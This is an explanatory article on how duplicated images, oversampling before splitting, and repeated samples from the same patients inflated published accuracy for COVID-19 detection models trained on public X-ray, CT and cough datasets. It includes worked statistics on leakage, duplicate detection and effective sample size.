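# Data leakage and shortcut learning in COVID-19 detection models built on public images and recordings

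## How COVID-19 detection models were built and scored

COVID-19 detection models are machine-learning programs that estimate, from a medical image or sound recording, whether a person is infected with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers published thousands of studies of such models from 2020 on, and many reported accuracy above 90%. Much of that accuracy came from how researchers assembled their data. Some test sets contained copies of training samples, which is a form of data leakage. In other cases, models could infer the diagnosis from which hospital took an X-ray or which phone recorded a cough, which is a form of shortcut learning. Both problems occur throughout machine learning, but they are unusually clear in COVID-19 models because many teams worked on the same task with the same few public datasets, which other researchers could download and check.

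### The task and the hurry

A model takes a chest X-ray, a slice from a CT scan (computed tomography, which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-rays), a recorded cough or a spoken sentence, and produces a score for infection. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Some image models instead choose among normal, pneumonia from another cause, and COVID-19. To train and grade a model, researchers need to know who was infected. The usual reference is the PCR test (polymerase chain reaction), which detects the virus's genetic material in a swab from the nose or throat. In practice the reference was often weaker. Many sound datasets rely on volunteers' own reports. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, found that the source of the label was unspecified for most positive X-rays in one widely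 used collection.

PCR was also a bottleneck, which led people to look for alternatives. In *COVID-Net*, Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) described the test as slow, laborious and in short supply. They argued that most hospitals already had X-ray machines and that staff could wheel a portable unit into an isolation room. Hospitals didn't have enough radiologists to read the images, but software might help. In *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020) hoped for tools that could sort patients where PCR tests had run out. Screening by sound could be cheaper still. In *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19*, Budd, Baker and colleagues (2022) describe it as non-invasive and affordable, using a device that people already own.

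Between March and May 2020, five professional bodies, including the Fleischner Society and the American College of Radiology, advised against diagnosing COVID-19 from imaging alone. A longer paper by Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020), also titled *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, summarises their reasons: a normal chest image does not rule out infection, and an abnormal one is not specific to COVID-19. If some infected people have clear lungs, chest images cannot identify every infection, so near-perfect scores should raise suspicion unless all the positive patients in the dataset had visible signs of disease on their images.

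Hospital data would have been the natural choice, but it was hard to get. Cohen and colleagues write that researchers had to submit a protocol to a hospital's ethics board, build a data system for that hospital, and then repeat the process at the next one. Many physicians were reluctant to share images even when patients had consented. Large datasets from a single hospital with both infected and uninfected patients were scarce, as Dhont and colleagues note, so researchers combined data that was already public.

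### The usual recipe

COVID-Net, an early open-source network from the University of Waterloo and the company DarwinAI, is a good example of how teams went about it.

Developers took most of their negative images from different sources than their COVID-19 images. For COVID-Net, Wang and colleagues took COVID-19 X-rays from four public repositories, but all of the normal X-rays and nearly all of the other pneumonia X-rays came from a set that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had prepared for a pneumonia-detection contest. Archives from before the pandemic were useful as negatives because none of their patients could have had COVID-19, but using them meant that the two classes differed in hospital, equipment and year as well as in disease.

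Developers then commonly shuffled the pooled samples and set aside a share, often a fifth, as the test set. Sometimes they also set aside a validation set for choosing the model's settings.

The training step uses a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numerical weights. Teams usually took a network already trained to sort everyday photographs from a large collection called ImageNet and continued training it on the medical images. COVID-Net went through the training data 22 times in batches of 64 images, and its makers rebalanced the batches so that the rare COVID-19 images appeared often enough to affect training. They also shifted, rotated, flipped and zoomed the images at random to make the training set more varied. In the journal version of *COVID-Net*, the team cropped the top 8% of every X-ray because hospitals often print text there.

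Last, the researchers ran the finished network on the held-out part and counted how often it was right. A held-out set can estimate performance on future patients if it resembles those patients and is independent of the training set. A random draw from a pool of public images makes the test set resemble the pool, which may not resemble future patients. The test set is also independent of the training set only if the pool contains no copies and no person appears twice.

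### The public datasets

The first public source of COVID-19 X-rays was a collection that Joseph Paul Cohen, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, began on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2020. It held 123 frontal images on 25 March 2020 and 679, from 412 people in 26 countries, that September. Cohen and colleagues extracted the images from PDF files of journal articles and from websites such as Radiopaedia, so they had no control over how publishers had processed them. They warned that the collection was "very biased and unbalanced" and poorly suited to ordinary benchmarking, but people used it that way anyway. In *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023) examined 46 papers on detecting or triaging COVID-19 from X-rays, and their reference lists link 26 of them to Cohen's collection.

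Two older archives supplied many of the negatives. ChestX-ray14, from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health, contains 112,120 frontal X-rays. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, used software to extract 14 disease labels from the radiologists' written reports. The RSNA contest images are a subset of ChestX-ray14. The other archive contains 5,856 children's X-rays, with and without pneumonia. According to the dataset card for *chest xray pneumonia* on Hugging Face, the patients were one to five years old and attended a single medical centre in Guangzhou, China. By the lists of Arias-Garzón and colleagues, 20 of the 46 papers used this archive.

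COVIDx, the dataset behind COVID-Net, is a remix dataset, assembled from other public datasets. The 2020 version contains 13,975 X-rays from 13,870 patients, but only 358 of the X-rays, from 266 patients, show COVID-19. *COVID-Net CXR-2* (2021) introduced a larger version with 16,656 patients from at least 51 countries. The project's CT dataset, described in *COVIDNet-CT* (2020), contains 104,009 images from 1,489 patients, or about 70 slices per patient.

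The COVID-19 Radiography Database, which a team at Qatar University posted on the data-science site Kaggle, began with 219 COVID-19 images, 1,341 normal images and 1,345 images of other viral pneumonia. De la Iglesia Vayá, Saborit and colleagues (2020) report these counts in *BIMCV COVID-19+*, but could find no patient count, ages or sexes for the database. They built their own dataset, BIMCV-COVID-19+, through the public health system in Spain's Valencian Region. They searched laboratory records for everyone with a positive PCR or antibody test between 26 February and 18 April 2020, and collected those people's chest images. The first release covered 1,311 patients from 11 hospitals.

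Sound data came mostly from volunteers. Coswara, a project of the Indian Institute of Science, asks visitors to its website to record breathing, coughs, sustained vowels and counting, and to report their own health status. *COVID-19 Sounds* (Xia, Spathis and colleagues, 2021) compares several datasets and lists 2,030 Coswara samples as of August 2021, 343 of them positive. It also lists COUGHVID, a crowdsourced set of 27,550 cough recordings, 1,156 of them self-reported positives. The paper's own Cambridge dataset is larger. It has 53,449 samples of breathing, coughing and reading aloud from 36,116 app users, and 2,106 of the samples came from people who reported a positive test. Virufy's labels are clinically confirmed, but the version in the comparison has 121 coughs from 16 people.

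### Reading the scores

Suppose a model examines 100 people, 20 of whom have the infection. A confusion matrix sets the model's answers against the truth:

| | Model output: positive | Model output: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Infected (20) | 15 | 5 |
| Not infected (80) | 8 | 72 |

Sensitivity is the share of infected people whom the test flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of uninfected people whom it correctly identifies as negative, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here 87%. Accuracy makes a model look better than it is when one class is much larger than the other. A program that answered "negative" for everyone in this group would be 80% accurate but would detect none of the infected people.

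Unweighted average recall (UAR) corrects for this by averaging the two shares, so each class counts equally regardless of how many people it has. In the example, UAR is (75% + 90%) / 2 = 82.5%. The program that always answers "negative" gets 50%, the same as guessing.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that the model scores a random positive above a random negative. For example, if two infected people score 0.9 and 0.4 and three uninfected people score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the infected person has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1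 is perfect.

### Two headline results from 2020

COVID-Net reached 93.3% accuracy on the COVIDx test set, against 90.6% for ResNet-50 and 83.0% for VGG-19, two standard image networks that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison. Its sensitivity to COVID-19 was 91%, and 98.9% of the images it labelled COVID-19 were in that class. These percentages fit a test set of 300 images, 100 per class, with 91 COVID-19 images detected and one false positive. With only about 100 COVID-19 images, sampling error alone gives the sensitivity a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 95%. Wang and colleagues called the network "by no means a production-ready solution", but the 93.3% figure tended to get more attention than this caution.

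In *COVID-19 Cough Classification using Machine Learning and Global Smartphone Recordings*, Pahar, Klopper and colleagues (2020) reported an AUC of 0.98 on coughs from the Coswara dataset. They compared 92 people who reported being infected with 1,079 who reported being healthy. With silences removed, the infected group's coughs totalled 4.24 minutes. To balance the classes during training, they used SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples of the rarer class. It combines the features *x* of one positive cough with those of a similar positive cough, *x'*, to create a new point, *x* + *u*(*x'* − *x*), where *u* is a random number from 0 to 1. They scored their models by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out a few cases for testing and training on the rest.

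Unlike many teams, Pahar and colleagues also tested their Coswara models on a second dataset, Sarcos, which they had collected mostly in South Africa from people with laboratory test results. The best model reached an AUC of 0.94 after a search for the 13 most useful features. The result looks encouraging, but Sarcos had only 18 positive and 26 negative participants, and 0.94 was the highest of several scores the team obtained.

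### Leakage, shortcuts and confounders

Data leakage occurs when a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, which makes its test score too high. In the simplest case, the training and test sets contain near-duplicates of the same X-ray, such as resized, cropped or recompressed copies. The network can memorise the training copy and match the test copy to it without learning anything about lungs. SMOTE can also cause leakage if a team applies it before splitting the data, because some of the synthetic training coughs are then blends of test coughs.

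A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the disease, such as a hospital's text marker on an X-ray. Unlike leakage, which lets a model recognise the test samples, a shortcut can influence its predictions even when the test images are new to it.

Shortcuts usually exist because of a confounder, a factor linked to both the label and the look or sound of a sample. If a team takes its COVID-19 images from adults and its negatives from the Guangzhou children, age is the confounder. The shortcut is whatever sign of age the network learns, perhaps a small rib cage or the parts of the body beyond the chest that children's X-rays often show.

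Leakage and shortcut learning need different remedies. Deleting copies and using a participant-level split, which keeps all of one person's data on the same side, prevents these forms of leakage. Wang and colleagues had already divided ChestX-ray14 by patient in 2017. Neither deleting copies nor splitting by participant stops a model from using children's rib cages as a shortcut, because they appear in every child's image on both sides of the split.

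Researchers distinguish an internal test, on held-out samples from the same sources as the training data, from an external test, on samples from other sources. Both leakage and shortcuts raise the internal score. Models usually score lower on an external test, but the drop does not show whether leakage or shortcuts caused it, and some of it may come from an ordinary change in the mix of patients. A good external score does not rule out shortcuts if both datasets share a confounder, for instance if the negative samples in both come from children and the positive samples from adults.

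## Copies of the same image or recording in training and test data

Public COVID-19 collections contain copies of the same image or recording because the people who compiled them drew on the same hospitals, journals and websites, and on one another's collections. When a team pools these collections and splits them at random, one copy of an X-ray will often go to the training set and another to the test set.

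### How the X-ray collections contain one another

*On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020) traced the images in each public collection to their origins, and Arias-Garzón and colleagues mapped several later collections. The table combines their accounts.

| Collection | Where its images come from |
|---|---|
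| Cohen collection | Journal articles, case-sharing websites, a hospital set from Hannover |
| COVID-19 Radiography Database (Qatar University) | Cohen collection, the SIRM website, 43 publications, the Guangzhou children's X-rays |
| COVIDx | Cohen collection, Figure 1 set, Actualmed set, COVID-19 images from the Radiography Database, RSNA contest images |
| RSNA contest images | ChestX-ray14 (first released as ChestX-ray8) |
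| BrixIA | Hospital X-rays from Italy, about 200 images from the Cohen collection |
| RYDLS-20 | Cohen collection, Radiopaedia, ChestX-ray14 |
| QaTa | SIRM, Radiopaedia, Chest Imaging |
| COVID-QU | QaTa, Cohen collection, SIRM, Eurorad, Radiography Database, RSNA contest images, Guangzhou children's X-rays, PadChest and others |

SIRM, the Italian society of radiology, posts COVID-19 cases online. Doctors also share cases on the websites Figure 1, Radiopaedia and Eurorad. PadChest is a Spanish hospital archive from before the pandemic.

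The same X-ray can enter one of these collections by several routes. An image from the SIRM website can reach COVID-QU directly or through QaTa, the Radiography Database or the Cohen collection. If it arrived by all four routes and the compilers didn't recognise the duplicates, it would be in the dataset four times.

COVIDx has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Cohen's images can enter it both directly and inside the Radiography Database. Its makers tried to remove duplicates by dropping entries that shared a source URL, but this works only if both collections recorded the same URL for the image. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found two COVIDx records, numbered 150 and COVID-00003a, that both describe a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1 °C and contain the same clinical notes. They gave the pair as an example and did not estimate how many others there were.

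Researchers who combine these collections still have to deal with the overlap between them. The 2026 study *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* used four public datasets: the Radiography Database, the Cohen collection, ChestX-ray14 and the RSNA images. The Radiography Database contains images from the Cohen collection, and the RSNA images are a subset of ChestX-ray14. The researchers excluded duplicates and split the data by patient where the datasets identified patients. Elsewhere they had to split by image, and they warned of "hidden duplication".

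Copies can also get into data that looks new. Barakat, Aach and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Chest X-ray for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, wanted to retrain COVID-Net and test it on hospital images from a company, E*HealthLine. They found that some of these images were already in COVIDx. One of the hospitals that supplied the company had also contributed to the Cohen collection. The team removed the copies before testing. Without this check, they would have tested the network partly on its own training images while believing the test was external.

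Remix datasets make copied images harder to find because they combine existing datasets under a new name. A team that trains on one remix and tests on another may not realise that the two share a source. In *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) found 112 COVID-19 X-ray datasets through Google's dataset search engine, but only three qualified for a detailed assessment of bias. Most of the others were remixes or came with no information about the images, and Kaggle hosted the great majority of these. The paper also cites a review by Roberts and colleagues (2021), which attributed the extremely optimistic results of chest-imaging models mainly to limitations in the datasets or to the way researchers had combined them.

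### Re-uploads, augmentation and oversampling

Re-uploading creates more copies. For example, the Guangzhou children's X-rays are on Kaggle, on Hugging Face and in the Radiography Database. Uploaders may also rename, resize or recompress the files, and resized or recompressed copies no longer match the originals byte for byte.

Some uploaded datasets deliberately include several versions of the same image. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) lists a Kaggle dataset whose web address mentions 10,000 COVID-19 X-ray images. The entry gives 104 cases and describes the data as "generated using data augmentation", which means adding altered versions of existing images. If both figures are right, the dataset has an average of nearly 100 images per case.

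Augmentation is safe if a team splits the original images first and then alters only the training images. If the team augments the images before splitting them at random, versions of one original end up in both the training and test sets. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, found an example in a popular Kaggle collection of brain MRI scans. Its test set contained 103 images with "aug" in their file names, and 101 of them matched an image in the training set.

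Oversampling before the split has the same effect. The simplest kind repeats samples from the rarer class until the classes are equal in size, which adds exact copies of the positives to the pool. SMOTE, described earlier, creates blends instead. With *u* = 0.1, a blend of a cough *x* and a similar cough *x'* is nine times closer to *x* than to *x'*. If *x* then goes into the test set and the blend into the training set, the model trains on something very close to a test sample.

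Balancing the classes by oversampling takes more than ten synthetic examples per infected person in a dataset like the one Pahar and colleagues used, where healthy people outnumber infected people by almost twelve to one. If the team creates these examples before splitting the data, some end up in the test set, and the team then measures sensitivity partly on artificial coughs built from training data. In cross-validation, the team has to redo the oversampling in each round, using only that round's training samples.

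*MLHNet-Lung*, a study of lung CT images from Kaggle, illustrates a safe order for preparing data. The researchers merged the 3,960 images in the dataset's existing training, validation and test folders, screened them for exact and near-duplicates, split the remaining originals, and only then made altered versions of the training images.

### What copies add to a score

A team puts a fraction *t* of the pool into the training set at random. A given test image has *m* copies in the pool, counting itself. Each of the other *m* − 1 copies goes into the training set with probability *t* and stays out with probability 1 − *t*. In a large pool these events are nearly independent, so the chance that every copy stays out is (1 − *t*)^(*m* − 1). The chance that at least one copy is in training is therefore

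*P* = 1 − (1 − *t*)^(*m* − 1).

With the common choice of *t* = 0.8, a test image that appears twice in the pool has an 80% chance of having its copy in training. The chance is 96% if the image appears three times and 99.2% if it appears four times. With nearly 100 versions per case, as in the augmented Kaggle dataset, a copy in training is practically certain.

If 376 of 1,000 pooled images form 188 identical pairs and the other 624 appear once, the pool has 812 unique images. When 80% of the pool is randomly assigned to training, about 0.376 × 0.8, or 30%, of the test images will have a copy in training, although deleting the duplicates would shrink the pool by only 19%.

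Call this share of test images *d*. If the model classifies a fraction *A*_copy of the images with copies correctly, and a fraction *A*_new of the rest, the observed accuracy is

*A*_observed = *d* · *A*_copy + (1 − *d*) · *A*_new.

If 30% of the test items are copies of training items (*d* = 0.3), and a model is right on 99% of the copies (*A*_copy = 0.99) and 75% of the items from new patients (*A*_new = 0.75), its measured accuracy is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.822. This is 7.2 percentage points higher than its accuracy on new patients, a difference equal to *d* × (*A*_copy − *A*_new).

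Copies can add several percentage points to a model's accuracy, but raising a mediocre model above 90% takes a great many of them. If a model gets 75% of new images right and 99% of copied ones, about 83% of the test images would need copies in the training data for its accuracy to reach 95%.

Any copies remaining in COVIDx are probably concentrated among the COVID-19 images, because the dataset drew on overlapping collections mainly for that class. In a test set with 100 images in each of three classes, if 30% of the COVID-19 images had copies in the training data, sensitivity would rise by the same 7.2 points but overall accuracy by only 2.4. Sensitivity, which matters most for a screening tool, would therefore be the more misleading of the two figures.

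The formula also assumes that the copied images are as hard to classify as the others. If they are not, part of the gap between *A*_copy and *A*_new would exist even without leakage, a problem that auditors have encountered in practice.

### How researchers find copies

A hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-256, turns the bytes of a file into a short code. Identical files always give the same code, and changing a single byte gives an unrelated one. Comparing these codes is fast and almost never produces a false match, but it misses a copy of an X-ray that has been saved again as a JPEG. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found no byte-identical files across the training and test sets of the Kaggle brain MRI collection. When they compared the images themselves, they found that 460 of the 1,600 test images had a near-duplicate in the training set.

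Hashing the decoded pixels rather than the file partly solves the problem, because it ignores metadata and file format. Duong and colleagues did this for the brain collection and found 114 test images that were pixel-identical to a training image. The result also depends on when the check is done. *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?* reports that in another brain MRI dataset, where file hashes had already been compared, nine test images became byte-identical to training images only after resizing.

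A perceptual hash is a code for roughly what an image looks like, so similar images get similar codes. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, applied one to 3D scans. They shrank each scan to 16 × 16 × 16 cells and recorded whether each cell was brighter than the median, which gave a 4,096-bit code. They treated two scans as duplicates if their codes differed in 100 bits or fewer.

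Of 5,000 pairs inspected by eye, the hash had flagged 1,000 using a strict threshold, and 989 of these were real duplicates. Of the 4,000 pairs it had not flagged, 974 were duplicates too, many of them different reconstructions or contrast phases of the same scan.

Ordinary perceptual hashes also miss flipped, rotated or cropped copies. In the brain collection, a first search by Duong and colleagues linked 757 test images to the training set. When they hashed every image in all eight combinations of rotation and reflection, and checked that the pixels matched, the number rose to 1,269. *From benchmark to user*, an audit of photographs for oral health screening, reports that 259 of 1,500 test images had a near-duplicate in training, and that 135 of these matched only after a reflection or a 180° rotation.

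Searches for duplicates can also match images of different people by mistake. This is a particular risk with chest X-rays because chests look broadly alike in a small grey picture. When Vangala and colleagues ran a common 64-bit hash on the Guangzhou children's X-rays, it flagged 93% of the test images as copies of training images.

They then shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels, adjusted for brightness and contrast, and computed the correlation between every test image and every training image. A correlation of 1 means that two images are the same apart from brightness and contrast. No test image reached their threshold of 0.98, although the typical best match was 0.90. Relying on the hash would have needlessly removed almost the whole test set.

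Another approach compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained neural network computes to represent images. Similar images have similar embeddings, so researchers look for copies of each test image among its nearest neighbours in the training set. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia tested this on everyday photographs in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025). At thresholds strict enough to avoid nearly all false matches, the method found every unaltered copy but only 8% to 16% of copies they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise changed. Looser thresholds would find more altered copies, but with medical images they would probably also match different patients with similar anatomy.

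Hashing the decoded signal finds exact copies of a recording, as hashing pixels does for images. Al Tawil, Bin Sheeha and Aburub (2026), in *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification*, hashed a public database of 3,541 heart recordings this way and found 301 exact copies. The method recognises a recording under a new file name or in a different folder. It would not recognise one that had been trimmed, made louder or converted to a lossy format such as MP3, because each changes the signal. A cough dataset could contain many such altered copies and still pass the check.

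### Counts and measured effects

Published counts of copies in named COVID-19 datasets are scarce. Some teams removed duplicates from their data. *CovidGAN* (2020), for example, merged three public X-ray collections and used an image hash to remove duplicates, which left 403 COVID-19 images and 721 normal ones. But a 2021 survey, *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images*, called it "highly likely" that some samples overlapped and noted that none of the studies it covered had discussed the problem. Without a count of the copies, nobody can work out how much of a published score came from them.

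Kirchhoff and colleagues examined 564,885 scans from 1,034 public medical imaging datasets, including some COVID-19 data, and found at least 118,487 duplicate pairs. Their perceptual hash found fewer than half of these, and the rest came from searches adapted to particular datasets and from tracing overlaps by hand. Removing the extra copies reduced the number of scans by 7.2%. This is an average over all kinds of scan, so it is a poor guide to any one collection, and the share of test scans with a copy in the training set can be much higher.

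The best evidence on how copies affect accuracy comes from datasets unrelated to COVID-19. The curator of the brain MRI collection had announced that its second version had no duplicates and no overlap between training and test images, but Duong and colleagues found that 79% of its test images had a copy in training. One reason was that the collection included 1,755 images from an older archive two to five times each, typically once mirrored and once not.

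Duong and colleagues trained the same models on the same images under two splits. The first split kept together the duplicates found in their early search. The second also kept together mirrored and rotated copies and, where they could identify the patients, all images of one patient. Accuracy was lower under the second split, by 3.3 to 7.8 percentage points for small classifiers trained on top of a fixed network and by 3.3 to 3.6 points for large networks retrained in full.

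The small classifiers lost 3.9 to 9.6 points on images that had a copy in training under the first split, 2.3 to 6.9 points on images that shared only a patient with the training set, and almost nothing on average on images with neither link. Leakage would produce this pattern. However, the total loss combines the effects of missed copies and shared patients, and it probably understates the full effect because the first split had already dealt with the more obvious copies.

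The same audit shows that comparing copied test images with clean ones can be misleading. On the original split, the retrained networks correctly classified at least 98% of the test images with a copy, but no more than 37% of the 87 images that had no link to the training set. Of those 87 images, 74 showed one type of tumour and came from an archive that had supplied none of the training images of that type, so the networks were probably struggling with an unfamiliar source as well as with new patients. Putting these numbers into the formula would suggest an enormous effect, but part of it would probably come from the change of source. In an earlier version of the study, a comparison of this kind had led the researchers to put the effect below half a point, an estimate they later called wrong.

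Vangala and colleagues got a different result from the same collection. They deleted 460 copied images from the test set and scored nine kinds of network again. Balanced accuracy (another name for UAR) rose by 0.009 on average, and the best network's score stayed at 0.950. They concluded that the networks were not relying on memory. But their search did not cover mirrored or rotated copies, so several hundred copies probably remained in the test set. They also flipped images at random during training, which would have made a mirrored copy about as useful to the network as a plain one. Their experiment therefore does not rule out that copies affected the scores.

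Copied images may also be harder than average, which can hide the effect of duplication on a model's score. In the oral health audit, on a scale where 1 is perfect, a detection model scored 0.771 on the full test set, 0.772 without the duplicates, and 0.660 on the duplicates alone.

The most striking effect is in the heart-sound study, where Al Tawil and colleagues write that several networks reached 100% accuracy without the safeguards against leakage. With the copies removed and each patient's recordings kept on one side of the split, the best network reached 93.4%. Duplicates alone probably cannot explain the difference. With 301 extra copies among 3,541 recordings and 70% of the data used for training, a random split would give at most about 12% of test recordings a copy in training. Even if a network got all of those right, its accuracy would rise from 93.4% to only about 94.2%. Copies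 could produce a perfect score if they made up nearly the whole test set, for example if someone tested on a folder of duplicated training files. Otherwise, the more likely cause is that recordings from the same patients were on both sides of the split.

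## Many samples from few people

Two recordings of the same patient can leak the label, and a search for duplicates will not find them because they are not copies. They often share a phone and a room as well as a voice, and in most COVID-19 datasets they also share a label. If a team puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can label the test recording correctly by recognising the person.

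### Thousands of images, dozens of patients

Many public datasets store each slice of a CT scan as a separate image file. Biaso and Soares describe a dataset of 2,482 "CT scans" from hospitals in São Paulo, 1,252 of them positive for SARS-CoV-2, but each "scan" is a single slice. Their abstract doesn't include the number of patients. A larger release, described in *A large dataset of real patients CT scans for COVID-19 identification*, has 4,173 images from 210 people, including 2,168 images from 80 infected patients, about 27 each. If the smaller release has the same average of about 20 images per person, its images come from about 120 people.

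Biaso and Soares's baseline model reached an F1 score of 97.3% (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct). It may do worse on new patients if slices from the same patient went to both sides of the split.

Teams have often split CT data by slice rather than by patient. *Deep Transfer Learning for COVID-19 Detection and Lesion Recognition* used 160,639 slices from 309 patients at a Wuhan hospital, an average of 520 per patient. The researchers divided the slices from the first 280 patients at random, four to one, between training and validation. With so many slices each, practically every patient was in both sets. The team apparently kept the other 29 patients for the test set, which would protect the final score, but a validation score inflated by this overlap is a poor guide for choosing settings.

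Using whole scans as samples does not remove the problem, because some patients are scanned more than once. In *Deep Learning–Based COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification Using Chest CT Images*, 929 infected patients from one archive had 1,544 scans and 95 from another had 281, so the researchers split the data by patient. Follow-up X-rays cause the same problem on a smaller scale, with Cohen's collection averaging about 1.6 per person.

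Cough datasets can be even smaller. Virufy's makers cut recordings from 16 people into single coughs, which gave 121 samples, 48 positive and 73 negative. If a team puts a random 80% of these coughs in the training set, a test cough from someone with the average 7.6 coughs will almost certainly come from a person who also has a cough in training. The probability is above 99.99%, using the formula for copies in the previous section.

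*Diagnosis of COVID-19 and Non-COVID-19 Patients* (Maleki, 2021) combined the Virufy coughs with 59 from NoCoCoDa, a set of coughs taken from broadcast interviews with ten COVID-19 patients. That made 180 coughs from at most 26 people. Maleki trained on 179 coughs, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every cough. The best classifier labelled each cough using the most similar ones in the training data, and it made three errors, an accuracy of 98.3%. Since the training data nearly always included other coughs by the same person, usually from the same recording, this kind of classifier could score that well without detecting any sign of the disease. Maleki also used these test scores to choose the model's settings. All the interview coughs were positive, so the sound of a broadcast was another possible shortcut.

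### How many independent samples a dataset contains

Ten coughs from one person tell researchers less than one cough from each of ten people. Statisticians measure the difference with the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise estimate:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Here *n* is the total number of samples, *m* is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between results on samples from the same person. If ρ is 0, these results are no more alike than results from different people. If ρ is 1, a person's second sample adds no information.

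The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose the model's result on each sample has variance σ². The average of *m* results from one person has variance σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*, which is larger than the σ²/*m* for independent results because one person's results are positively correlated. Averaging over all *n*/*m* people divides this by *n*/*m*, which gives σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*n*. An average of *n*_eff independent results has variance σ²/*n*_eff, and setting the two variances equal gives the formula.

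For Virufy, *n* is 121 and *m* is 121/16, or about 7.6. With an assumed ρ of 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 6.56 × 0.8 = 6.25, so the 121 coughs are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. At ρ = 0.5 they would be equivalent to about 28, and at ρ = 1 to exactly 16. The formula assumes that everyone contributes equally. If a few people supplied most of the coughs, the effective number would be smaller.

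Taking more samples from each person soon stops helping. With the same ρ of 0.8, the 2,168 slices from the 80 infected patients from São Paulo are equivalent to about 99 independent samples, and more slices from these patients could not raise that number above 100.

The effective sample size determines how precisely a test can measure accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 90% of the Virufy coughs correctly. If all 121 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 94%. With 19 independent samples, it would run from about 69% to 97%.

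Sensitivity is harder to measure, because only infected people count toward it. At 7.6 coughs each, the 48 positive coughs would come from about six people. If the coughs were independent and a model detected all 48, its true sensitivity would very likely be above 93%. But if each infected person counts only once, a perfect score on six people gives an interval from 54% to 100%. These intervals cover only chance variation in who took part, so they would be too high if the same people were also in the training set.

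### Han and colleagues' experiment with shared participants

Han, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Sounds of COVID-19*, measured the effect of having the same participants in both the training and test sets. This was one of several experiments in which they deliberately introduced flaws into their data, for instance by making most of the negatives female or changing the mix of languages.

The researchers kept 5,240 samples from the Cambridge app recordings, made by 2,478 English speakers who had reported a test result. They then chose 1,000 of these people, half of them infected, with similar mixes of age and sex in the infected and uninfected groups. Each sample consisted of coughs, breathing and a sentence read aloud. A network already trained on general audio converted each sound into a list of numbers, and a small classifier combined the three lists.

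For the proper test, the team used 800 people for training and validation and the other 200 for testing. For comparison, they pooled the samples of the same 1,000 people, about 1.5 each, shuffled them, and split them in the same ratio without regard to who had made them. They then trained the same network again. The 2021 preprint by Han and colleagues breaks down the results:

| Test samples | People | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
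|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant-level split | 200 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Random split, everyone | 282 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Random split, person also in training | 109 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Random split, person not in training | 173 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The bottom two rows are the most useful because they come from the same trained model. On people who were not in its training data, the model did about as well as the one from the participant-level split. Its whole gain over that model came from people who were in its training data. The 95% intervals for the AUCs, 0.85–0.95 for people in the training data and 0.62–0.77 for the others, do not overlap. People who record themselves repeatedly may be easier to classify for other reasons, such as being more ill, which could explain part of the gap.

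Overall sensitivity rose only from 0.65 to 0.71 under the random split, although the 0.84 figure is often compared directly with 0.65. Of the 161 positive test samples, 62 came from people who were also in the training set. Sensitivity was 0.84 on those samples and 0.63 on the other 99, which gives (62 × 0.84 + 99 × 0.63) / 161 = 0.71 overall. In a dataset with 7 or 27 samples per person, a random split would leave nearly every test sample with someone from the training set, so overall sensitivity would be much closer to the figure for shared participants.

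Even with 1,000 people, small subgroups gave very imprecise results. Only ten participants with asthma were infected, and Han and colleagues' model had a sensitivity of 0.33 for them, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.64.

### Whether a cough identifies a person

People can often be identified by their speech, but it is less obvious that a cough is enough. *The Lancet Digital Health* published an exchange on this in 2021, beginning with *COVID-19 detection from audio*, a comment by Coppock, Jones and colleagues on seven problems in the field. One was that models are good at identifying speakers, so researchers must keep the participants in training and test data separate. They added that several datasets, including one by Humberto Perez-Espinosa's group, had not recorded who the participants were.

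Perez-Espinosa, Timonet-Andreu and Andreu-Perez (2021), in *Bias and privacy in AI's cough-based COVID-19 recognition*, replied that their own training and test sets had no participant in common. But they objected to treating coughs like speech, calling the evidence that anyone could easily identify a person in a large database by cough alone "inconclusive". They also suggested that including positive and negative coughs from the same person, in the training set only, might teach a model to separate the infection from the individual, though they said this needed more study.

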